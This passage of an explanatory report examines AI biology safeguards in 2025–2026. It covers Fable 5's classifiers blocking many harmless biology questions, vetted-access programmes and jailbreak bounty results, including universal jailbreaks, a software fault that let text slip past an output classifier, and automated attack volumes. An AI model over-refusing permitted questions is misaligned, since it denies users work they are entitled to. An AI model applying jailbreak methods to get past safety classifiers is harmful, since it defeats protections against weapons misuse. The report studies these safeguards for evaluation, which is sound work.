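| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the narrower scope, including those blocked under the wider one. The blocked questions included one on natural selection in giraffes and another on how many phases of matter can coexist in a mixture.

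Fable 5 blocked 36 per cent of the harmless questions overall, but that figure depends on the choice of subjects. It blocked 72 per cent of the 60 questions related to biology, chemistry or medicine, and none of the other 60.

The study also emphasizes that school biology fared worse than virology. With 15 questions in each subject, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the classifier treated the two subjects alike. The questions were the first 15 in each file rather than a random sample, the tester asked each one only once, and people rarely ask Claude to answer exam questions with a single letter. The study covers only the first days after launch and warns that Anthropic could change the classifier at any time. Its results do fit Anthropic's later statement that it had launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked".

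In this test, blocked questions returned an error message instead of an answer from Opus, perhaps because the tester ran each question as a separate automated job. According to the study, such an error can halt the whole session when one agent directs several others.

### The update of 7 August

Anthropic replaced the launch classifier after a little under six weeks of public use, not counting the weeks when nobody could use the model. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier using the same process as in 2025, this time with the aim of letting more content through.

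In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products. Anthropic expected this to help people understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results or learn biology, and to give doctors and nurses more support with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

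The 85 per cent is an average over everyone who asks about biology, so a student who had been blocked every day might now never see a fallback, while a protein designer might notice no difference. To get these abilities, researchers had to get an exemption through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier catches. Suppose, as an invented example, that the launch classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests a day, 10 of them dangerous, and that its replacement blocks 150. Fallbacks have fallen by 85 per cent whether those 150 include all 10 dangerous requests or only 5.

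Judging the second possibility requires knowing the recall of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful examples. Anthropic's announcement gives neither figure. It says only that the company checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. The system card for the next model, published in September, has a section on how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse, but its chapter on chemical and biological risks has no equivalent. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July, so it describes the safeguards before the update.

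Recall may not have fallen much, because most of the newly permitted questions, about symptoms or school biology, were never close to weapons work. A classifier can stop blocking them without going near the dual-use boundary. But a narrower margin leaves less room for error, and attackers who disguise their requests as clinical or educational questions now have more permitted questions to imitate. Without a published figure, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the check was adequate.

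### Fable 5.1 and the state of the blocks in autumn

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the new model was modestly more capable in biology and chemistry but still fell short of CB-2. Biology specialists who had tested both models rated Fable 5.1's help as equal to or lower than Fable 5's. In another exercise, teams of biologists spent 16 hours using the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest that the model gave real help, but the exercise cannot measure how much because it had only five teams and no group working without the model.

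Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, where the model had improved more. It therefore adjusts the margin by subject, and a more capable successor could lead it to widen the margin in biology too.

In late October 2026, Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advised against using either Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. A "large fraction" of dual-use biology requests went to Opus 5. The checks covered everything the model read, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user could trigger a block with a document that someone else had written. After a switch, the conversation stayed on Opus until the user changed it back, and it could switch again if the original request was still in the conversation.

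Anthropic also billed for biology requests that a classifier blocked before Fable had written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. It said that charging would disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's scope, so blocks on dual-use research count as correct, as they did under OpenAI's 2025 rule. The low rate is therefore good news for patients and students, but it is little guide to how often laboratory researchers are blocked.

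### Whether OpenAI or Google blocked as broadly

Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have blocked ordinary biology questions as widely as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. In SecureBio's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly all of the harmless biology questions, and Google's stricter filters in July barely changed Gemini's result. The tests cover only some of the two firms' models and none released after the summer.

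OpenAI and Anthropic were more alike in how they treated research work. OpenAI's 2025 rule against detailed dual-use help was roughly the one Anthropic adopted for Fable 5 in August 2026, and GPT-5.5 refused most of the harmless protein-design requests in the test by Weidener and colleagues. When OpenAI's 2025 system blocked a request, it withheld or interrupted the answer, whereas a biologist using Fable 5 in the Claude app could usually still get one from Opus.

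## Access programmes for vetted researchers

Biologists whose work keeps triggering the classifiers may be able to get some of the blocks removed through trusted access programmes. The firm checks who they are, where they work and what the work is for, then gives them a model that answers more requests than the public version. Anthropic introduced such a programme with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI has offered a separate line of biology models on these terms since April 2026. Google is not known to run a comparable programme.

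The firms also make other offers to scientists that leave the classifiers' blocks in place. Anyone with an account can use a generally available model, but its classifiers apply the same rules to a virology professor as to an anonymous user. Free credits and subscriptions lower the price without changing which questions the model will answer. With fallback, a weaker model may answer a blocked question, but the stronger model remains unavailable for that question.

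In August 2026 Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientists, and credits of up to $50,000 per project for successful applicants. The announcement said researchers in biology and chemistry would "still be limited to our Opus-class models". That November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* promised as many as 200,000 researchers free ChatGPT Plus, which is an ordinary subscription.

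Fallback can also mix answers from two models in the same study, which is a problem mainly for research. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article from a consultancy that advises life science companies, recommends that laboratories record which model produced each result and log every fallback. Users of the Claude app can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation. This avoids mixing models but leaves the blocked question unanswered.

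### Anthropic's exemptions of 2025

Anthropic expected its first biological classifiers to obstruct some legitimate dual-use work, and its May 2025 safeguards report described a process for granting exemptions. Staff vetted each organisation by hand, considering whether it was legitimate, had basic security and had a record of complying with applicable rules. An organisation that passed could get an exemption from particular classifier actions. Anthropic continued to monitor its use and kept the right to switch the blocks back on.

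As in the shadow trial, Anthropic can let a vaccine laboratory's answers through while still recording what the classifier would have blocked.

Anthropic recognised that someone could abuse an exemption or steal an exempt organisation's API key. Either would help an attacker more than most jailbreaks, because the attacker could ask plainly and get the model's best answers until someone noticed. Anthropic relied on continued monitoring and its search for leaked keys to catch this.

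Exempt users are probably harder to monitor than others. A run of flagged virology questions is unusual on an ordinary account and may prompt a closer look. Such questions are routine on a virology institute's account, so the AI company's staff would have to notice a change in the kind of question or in who was asking.

### Anthropic's programmes in 2026

Claude Fable 5's wider blocks made exemptions more important. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, the versions with fewer safeguards. In its August announcement, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life science professionals access to Mythos-class models for research and development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants and expected to "share more and increase access soon". It did not say how many had joined, how it had chosen them or what part the government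 played in the decisions.

Anthropic's documents for Mythos 5.1, released in September, refer to a Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs quotes Anthropic describing it as an "invite-only beta" with reduced biology safeguards for advanced life sciences researchers. This may be the programme Anthropic was building with the government, but the descriptions don't mention each other.

The word "reduced" is accurate, because Mythos 5.1 still runs classifiers, and they cover the same categories of content as Fable's, according to Anthropic's developer guide, quoted in the same article. IntuitionLabs infers that vetted users face the same checks at a different threshold. The difference could equally lie in the classifiers' scope, as it did when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's blocks in August. Virology, toxicology and molecular design, which stayed blocked on Fable, are the obvious candidates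 for what the programme unlocks, but Anthropic has not published a list.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic had opened the programme to general applications by December 2026, so a biologist without an invitation still used Opus, with its narrower classifiers.

Anthropic's grants for research on rare diseases, open to applicants until 2 August 2026, paid for the use of Opus or other generally available models approved for biology. Projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". This is the clearest sign that Anthropic continued to exempt particular users, as it had in 2025, alongside the Mythos programme.

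### OpenAI's special access and GPT-Rosalind

In 2025 OpenAI announced special access for life science institutions, to make up for its rule against detailed dual-use help. The first product based on this approach, GPT-Rosalind, came out on 16 April 2026, nine months after ChatGPT agent. OpenAI initially offered it only to enterprise customers in the United States, and early users included Moderna, Amgen and the Allen Institute.

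OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have governance that can prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved people on secure systems. The more detailed application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, asked for a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. The person submitting it also had to pass a government ID check.

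OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes the model that approved customers get. OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. It also left out the automated monitors that block answers in real time on its general models, which made vetting customers the main safeguard.

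After granting access, OpenAI looks for signs of misuse with automated classifiers, account records, information from the customer and, in some cases, specialist review. It compares the customer's activity with the approved purpose, and can ask questions, narrow access or withdraw it. Like Anthropic's offline monitoring, these checks happen only after the model has answered.

The June model was only slightly more capable than GPT-5.5, the general model. It succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time on tasks from practising life scientists, against 58.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, and scored 21.6 per cent on genomics analysis, against 20.4 per cent. Since GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless protein-design requests in RefusalBench, an approved laboratory probably gained more from no longer having such requests blocked than from the model's extra training.

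The next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI added no biology training and changed only what the model would answer and who could use it, which completely separated the two effects. Anthropic distinguishes Mythos from Fable in much the same way.

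OpenAI tested both versions on unpublished questions that it had written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covering knowledge relevant to making a biological threat. Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. When OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers, Astra scored 63.3 per cent and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3 per cent. The 15-point gap is a rough measure of what vetted access adds on this test. OpenAI probably intended many of Astra's refusals, because the questions were deliberately close to weapons work.

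GPT-Rosalind-6 also refused more of the questions than the previous version, which had refused 1.8 per cent. OpenAI kept the older version available, so an approved laboratory could choose between a more capable model and one that refused less.

### Tiers, laboratories and biodefence

By November OpenAI had divided its approved customers into two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Research tier is for advanced work and includes GPT-Rosalind-6. The Discovery tier is for "everyday scientific work", such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments, and uses version 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. An organisation approved for Discovery must pass another review to join the Research tier.

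Discovery lets OpenAI approve organisations that it might turn down for Research. It also requires laboratories to apply for access to a model that OpenAI recommends for planning experiments, which is an ordinary part of biologists' work.

In May, OpenAI added a programme for defensive work, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The programme offers sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind to developers working on subjects such as early detection and outbreak modelling, and has a separate route for selected government bodies in the United States and allied countries. Users include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

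On 15 October, OpenAI opened a separate access route for university laboratories with *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. According to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, each approved laboratory gets up to 30 free seats for up to 12 months. The plan is for US universities and excludes the API, which a team would need to connect the model to its own software.

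### Google's missing route

Google has no known access programme for vetted researchers, which mattered little while Gemini answered most biology questions. The BioTIER test includes 398 prompts that models are meant to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about 181 of them before Google tightened its filters in July 2026, and about 293 afterwards. BioTIER's experts would have let a model discuss 149 of the 398 with a verified scientist.

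That leaves 249 prompts that a model should refuse even to a verified scientist. If Gemini had refused all of them, it would still have refused about 44 of the 149. The earlier total of 181 refusals might have included none of the 149. Google's new filters must therefore block some questions that the experts thought a verified scientist should be able to ask, and Google offers no known way for scientists to verify themselves.

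The table compares the schemes as they stood in autumn 2026, except for Anthropic's first exemptions, which it gives as announced in 2025.

| Scheme | Who is eligible | How the firm vets | What it unlocks | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exemptions (2025) | Organisations with legitimate dual-use work | Manual review of legitimacy, security and compliance | Particular classifier blocks on Claude Opus 4 | None known |
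| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Advanced life science researchers, by invitation | Criteria not public | Mythos-class models with reduced biology safeguards | None known |
| GPT-Rosalind, Research tier | Approved organisations worldwide | Business, identity, governance and security checks, and review of the intended use | GPT-Rosalind-6 and 5.5, with far fewer refusals | None known |
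| GPT-Rosalind, Discovery tier | Approved organisations worldwide | The same application, with a separate decision on the tier | Version 5.5, with stricter monitoring than Research | None known |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Verification through the head of the laboratory | GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT, without the API | Up to 30 seats per laboratory |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified developers worldwide with defensive projects | Review of each proposal, the team and its security | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API | None known |
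| Google | No known scheme | None known | None known | None known |

### A graduate student without an institutional account

Suppose a doctoral student in microbiology pays for her own subscription and her requests keep being blocked. She can't apply for the Rosalind Academic Plan herself, because the application must come from the head of her laboratory or someone designated to lead it. Her university email address does not give her access either, because OpenAI does not extend one laboratory's approval to the rest of a university. She can get a seat only if her university is in the United States and her supervisor applies successfully.

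OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits applications for its general free programme to faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years, so students cannot apply. During the pilot, students could join by invitation but could not apply independently, according to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Anthropic provides free seats through the head of a laboratory, and its verification programme is by invitation.

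A first-year doctoral student fits the 2025 thresholds' description of a novice. She differs from an attacker mostly in her setting, which includes a supervisor who knows the project, a safety committee and laboratory colleagues who would notice odd behaviour. Students are routed through their supervisors because a firm can check this setting more easily than a student's intentions. The requirement also unfairly shuts out students whose supervisors never fill in the form.

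### A small firm abroad

A ten-person biotechnology company in Kenya or Portugal could not have used GPT-Rosalind at its launch. OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide in June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*) and ended it on 11 September. The remaining obstacles are administrative. The company needs a Business or Enterprise agreement with OpenAI, and must show that it restricts access, guards against misuse by insiders and has someone responsible for safety. A large drug company already has staff for this work, but a small one may have to give it to a scientist.

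A small company may find the biodefence programme easier to join. OpenAI invites small and midsized companies to apply to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* and pays for their use of the model. But it gives priority to projects with a clear plan to distribute results for public benefit, which may not suit a company whose value lies in its patents. OpenAI's ordinary terms also forbid putting GPT-Rosalind inside a product for customers, so a firm that sells software to other biologists could not lift the blocks for its users even if it were approved.

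The company can only wait for an invitation from Anthropic. Anthropic has not said whether organisations outside the United States may join a programme run in partnership with the US government.

### A credentialed scientist with a dangerous project

The hardest case for any vetting scheme is an established researcher at a respectable institute who wants help with work that is itself dangerous, such as studying a pathogen by altering it in a way that could make it spread more easily. Anthropic's 2025 criteria concerned the organisation, so she could meet all of them.

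Reviewing the project as well as the person closes part of this gap. OpenAI asks for a credible use case, and its biodefence application has a section on biosecurity. Anthropic's rules for its AI for Science credits require a biosecurity assessment of each application, although the credits do not remove any blocks. But reviewers work from the applicant's own description, and research plans change. Even if the description is honest, the decision also depends on whether the knowledge is worth the risk. Biologists themselves disagree about that, and a software company has no special authority to settle it.

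Monitoring is also weakest for vetted researchers. An expert already has most of the skills needed for misuse and may need only a few answers rather than weeks of help. Some of her dangerous questions would match her approved purpose. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card acknowledges that some legitimate work needs "contextual review" for this reason.

OpenAI leaves part of the oversight to its customers. Infobae reports that organisations using GPT-Rosalind-6 must have qualified people review the model's results before using them in experiments or publications. For a well-intentioned but dangerous project, this review is only as good as the institute's own safety committee, which would exist without OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution is to refuse to help with outright weaponisation and to keep a record of the conversations in case something goes wrong.

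### Delay and unequal access

Researchers complained mostly about the questions Fable 5 blocked, but exemptions were also slow to arrive. When the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained in July, Anthropic had not yet announced that anyone had enrolled in its new access programme. That announcement came on 27 August, eleven weeks after Fable 5's release. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own protein designers had been using Mythos 5, which the company withheld from most other biologists, including potential competitors.

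After OpenAI approves an application, an owner or administrator of the account must still accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation before anyone can use the model. In large organisations, GPT-Rosalind-6 also starts with a two-week preview, during which it is off unless an administrator enables it. OpenAI says it receives too many applications to give detailed explanations to applicants its biodefence programme turns down. They may revise and resubmit, but have to guess what was wrong.

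The inequality results from the order in which the firms opened access. OpenAI began with large American companies, then added governments and biodefence projects in May, eligible organisations in other countries in June, and US academic laboratories without enterprise agreements in October. A university laboratory outside the United States can apply through an institutional agreement or with a biodefence project, but has no equivalent of the free academic plan.

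The firms have responded mainly by widening their programmes. Anthropic argued in June that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model's release for everyone, and promised in August to increase access. OpenAI described its biodefence programme as an early step and said it would keep refining how people can join. These are reasonable responses to complaints about speed, but they do less for researchers whose country or career stage falls outside the criteria.

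The firms also have a security reason to expand slowly. If each approved organisation has a chance p of a stolen key or a rogue insider in a given year, and these events are independent, the chance of at least one among n organisations is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 0.5 per cent, a value invented for illustration, the chance of at least one incident would be about 5 per cent with 10 organisations and about 92 per cent with 500. Most such incidents would have nothing to do with weapons, and monitoring might catch the rest. But if a programme is large enough to be fair to thousands of small laboratories, the firm running it has to assume that some accounts will fall into the wrong hands. Adding a laboratory with weak security raises the risk more than adding one with strong security, so the firms' security conditions make sense even though they favour richer laboratories.

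Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the firms have struck this balance. Anthropic and OpenAI give precise totals for their free subscriptions, which leave the blocks in place, but neither is known to have published how many organisations have had blocks lifted, how many applied or how long a decision takes. The exemptions could be reaching most of the biologists whom the classifiers obstruct, or only a few dozen well-connected institutions.

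## What the jailbreak bounties found

Blocking biologists by mistake is easier to justify if the classifiers also stop people who try to get past them. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested whether they do partly through jailbreak bounties, in which a firm lists questions its safeguards should block and pays outsiders who can make the model answer them. Software companies have long paid for reports of security flaws in this way, and Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne, a company that organises such schemes.

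### What a bounty measures

A bounty measures how much effort skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak under rules the firm sets. The firm chooses the questions, the time allowed, the reward, the feedback participants get and how much detail counts as an answer. Changing any of these can change the result even if the classifiers stay the same.

Anthropic has marked answers in most of its bounties with a method from Sharma and colleagues' January 2025 paper. A helpful-only model answers each question, and a language model turns the details that recur in those answers into a marking scheme. Another language model then counts how many of the scheme's details appear in a participant's answer. The answer passes if it scores at least half the helpful-only model's average.

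An attacker needs only half marks to succeed, so a system that nobody fully beats has some margin of safety. But the scheme only counts details, and doesn't account for whether a missing one would have ruined the procedure. Sharma and colleagues found that some answers scored points mainly because they were very long. They acknowledged that the method did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from information that would help someone act.

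### Anthropic's programme of 2024

Anthropic announced its first bounty on classifiers in the summer of 2024. Its *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against safeguards the company had not yet released.

Some accounts of the programme give 405 participants and others 183. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405 of them, but only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by a classifier at least three times. The smaller number better reflects how many people seriously tried.

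Over two months, participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind classifiers for CBRN content, looking for one method that would get it to answer ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's publicity used the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". Even that may be too high, because the researchers calibrated the estimate with the hours participants reported.

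Participants submitted 113 reports. None had answers to all ten questions, even when the researchers accepted half the detail an unguarded model gave, and nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Only four reports had an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest. Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

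One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair if the aim is to judge the method, but a real attacker could still have exploited the fault.

The more serious qualification is that the prototype refused about 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic, too much for any firm to sell it as a product. Sharma and colleagues later built an improved version for the same CBRN subjects. It refused about 1.74 per cent and stopped more of the participants' old prompts than the prototype had. But nobody in the programme had attacked the improved version, so this result shows only that it resists attacks designed for a different system.

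The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. With refusal training alone, about 14 per cent succeeded. An input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent. Even a model without safeguards gave a passing answer only about 16 per cent of the time, probably because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were of little use.

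To connect the result to real-world risk, Sharma and colleagues imagined a scientific process with N steps, where an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The 60 per cent comes from their best participant. The chance of detailed answers at every step is then:

chance = 0.6ᴺ

The formula gives an attacker about an 8 per cent chance of success for five steps and 0.6 per cent for ten. The researchers called the model illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who can try again the next day, or fill a gap from a textbook, would do better than the formula suggests.

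### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of its classifiers. The challenge had eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and participants had to answer each one before moving on to the next. Nearly 14,000 people spent a total of more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic based its analysis on the 339 who got past the first question. They accounted for about 3,700 of those hours.

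Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic later estimated that they needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. One of the four was a pair, which is why HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* refers to four teams.

Anthropic sometimes reports four successes and sometimes one universal jailbreak. Both are correct, because only one of the four successful entries used a single method that worked throughout. Anthropic called another borderline because its method needed substantial changes for some questions. The remaining two combined several jailbreaks. Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It then decided to reward the other two entries as well, for a total of $55,000.

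Which count matters depends on what an attacker wants. Any of the four entries would satisfy someone who needs only those eight answers. A universal jailbreak is more useful to someone who expects to ask more questions or wants to share the method. Even participants who had answered seven questions needed at least another three hours for the eighth, and the sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic marker.

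Real attackers have no grader to tell them whether an answer is correct. They can find out only by trying it, which is slow and may be dangerous. Anthropic pointed out that its challenge was easier than a real attack for this reason and because it left the classifiers unchanged all week. In practice, staff would investigate repeated flags and repair weaknesses.

The one-week limit probably reduced the number of people who finished. Fifty hours in a week is more than seven hours a day, and anyone who would have needed 100 hours was recorded as a failure.

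Anthropic also concluded that jailbreaks usually made the model's answers worse. Across all eight questions in this challenge, passing answers earned about 70 per cent of the points the unguarded model earned, though on one question they slightly outscored it. But the pass marks ranged from 42 to 91 per cent of the unguarded model's average score, depending on the question, and Anthropic acknowledged that participants moved on as soon as they passed. The scores may therefore mostly reflect where people chose to stop.

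The marker's errors had little effect. It refused to mark about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question, but most people submitted again. Anthropic estimated that better marking would have changed 0.26 per cent of the results. It re-marked the work of the two people who had answered seven questions and failed the last.

### From a chemical test to biological classifiers

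None of these people attacked the biological classifiers that Anthropic put on Claude Opus 4 three months later. Those classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and both differences tend to make a system easier to beat. The change of subject from chemistry to biology could have made a jailbreak easier or harder, since difficulty varied so much between questions even within one list. The 50-hour average is therefore a rough indication of what the method can do, and a poor guide to how long a biological jailbreak of Claude Opus 4 would have taken.

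Anthropic invited experienced red-teamers to attack an unreleased version of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, for up to $25,000 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). On 22 May, the day Claude Opus 4 came out, the participants moved to a new programme on that model. Anthropic's safeguards report from the same month lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000, with more money for jailbreaks that were more universal and gave better answers.

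The same report says that the bounty and other red-teaming had found several methods of extracting information relevant to weapons. In most cases the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's, but Anthropic conceded that "this has varied". Anthropic had remedies for all the methods, but it did not say how many there were or how many hours people had spent finding them. This result is therefore harder to weigh than the two earlier ones, even though it concerns a system much closer to the product.

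Anthropic calculated that a universal jailbreak that took 50 hours to find would earn $520 an hour, but only a winner of the top reward would earn this. The public challenge paid $55,000 for the 3,700 hours that its 339 participants spent, an average of about $15 an hour. The 2024 programme paid about $20 an hour on the same basis. Someone with rare skills has to consider the likelihood of earning nothing, and may find better-paid work.

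Anthropic also recognised that its bounty would lose much of its value if universal jailbreaks sold for more on a black market. It said it would watch for such sales and for a fall in the number of active participants, and listed higher rewards as one possible response. By March 2026, the maximum reward for a new universal jailbreak had reached $35,000, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Participants in this standing programme get free access to the classifiers on Anthropic's most advanced model and try to get answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Because the questions are about biology, the programme avoids the mismatch of subject that weakened the 2025 challenge as evidence.

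Participants must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they are part of it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. This secrecy keeps effective attacks from people who would use them, but it also means that outsiders learn the results only when Anthropic chooses to publish them.

### Serious flaws per thousand attempts

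The fullest published results are in the January 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which covers the four systems compared earlier on cost and flag rate. They count a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack gets a system to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Because participants attacked some systems much more than others, they divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of attempts.

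| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per thousand attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | Four, found after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | One, found after 100 hours |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | None with as much detail as an unguarded model |
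| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | None, even at half the detail |

The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system are in addition to the one from the public challenge. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research mentions only the challenge jailbreak, so someone who read only the summary would think the older design had held up better than it did. The average of 27 hours is about half the 50 hours that challenge winners needed, although challenge participants reported their own hours and had no one-week limit.

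Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one serious flaw, after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the strongest result of the four. The figures point that way, but one flaw is very little evidence. At the oldest system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the last system would have produced 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. At the cascade's rate, they would have produced 1.7 on average. The last three systems are therefore too close to rank on this measure, although the oldest is probably the weakest.

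Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for narrower ones, and showed participants the old questions with their marking schemes. The better practice material should help attackers. Lower rewards for partial success may discourage people from reporting an attack that answers six of the eight questions, which would lower the count of serious flaws without making the classifiers any stronger. The systems also protected different models, though the researchers thought this mattered little.

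Dividing by attempts also has a weakness. The 198,000 attempts on the last system were spread over 1,736 hours, or about one every half a minute, which suggests that participants sent many of them with automated tools. Someone who runs a script overnight adds thousands of attempts and lowers the rate of flaws, even if the script never had a chance of working. Hours of skilled work are harder to estimate but probably a better measure of the effort a jailbreak takes.

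Cunningham and colleagues used questions about CBRN weapons in general and did not report biology separately, so their results can't show how hard it is to get biological answers.

### OpenAI's private bounties

OpenAI opened its first biological bounty on 17 July 2025, the day it launched ChatGPT agent. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make the system answer ten biological and chemical questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms in September and added a condition that the prompt must work "without prompting moderation", so a jailbreak that made the model answer but set off OpenAI's monitors would not win.

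The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications in April 2026 and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward.

| Opened | Model | Questions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 for one prompt, $10,000 for several |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 for one prompt, $10,000 for several |
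| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five | $25,000 for one prompt |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, with GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A fixed set, number not given | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |

OpenAI chose participants for all four of its programmes from applications or from a list of red-teamers it already trusted, and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. For the first three, it stated that the agreements covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's standing programme has similar rules, and only its February 2025 challenge was open to everyone.

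The prizes are hard to compare because the tasks differed. The GPT-5.5 prize required answers to five questions and the GPT-5 prize required ten. In an invented example, a prompt with an 80 per cent chance of working on any one question would answer all five about 33 per cent of the time but all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. By that measure the GPT-5.5 prize was easier to win, although participants had to work through a coding application. OpenAI also dropped the fixed reward for using several prompts and left such cases to its discretion. This made the bounty less informative about what attackers could do, since two of the four people or teams who beat Anthropic's challenge had used several prompts.

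OpenAI's announcements give the bounty terms but not the number of participants, the hours they spent or whether anyone won. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward for GPT-5.5 with less than three weeks of testing left. It would have had little reason to do so if someone had already found a universal jailbreak and it considered the matter closed, but it may also have wanted more people to try. Neither explanation is much evidence of how strong the safeguards are.

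It is unclear whether Google has run a bounty on Gemini's biological safeguards.

### When nobody wins

A bounty that ends without a winner gives some information about how rare successes are, and a simple formula shows how much. If a universal jailbreak takes m hours of collective work on average, and successes arrive at random, the chance of seeing none in H hours is:

chance = e^(−H/m)

If universal jailbreaks are found at a constant average rate, there is a 5 per cent chance of finding none in three times the average time needed to find one. The 2024 programme found none in 4,720 hours, so a universal jailbreak of its prototype is unlikely to have taken less than about 1,570 hours of the participants' collective time on average, but this doesn't show that one was impossible. The public challenge produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate there would be a 28 per cent chance of finding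 none in 4,720 hours, so the prototype may have been no stronger than the system in the public challenge.

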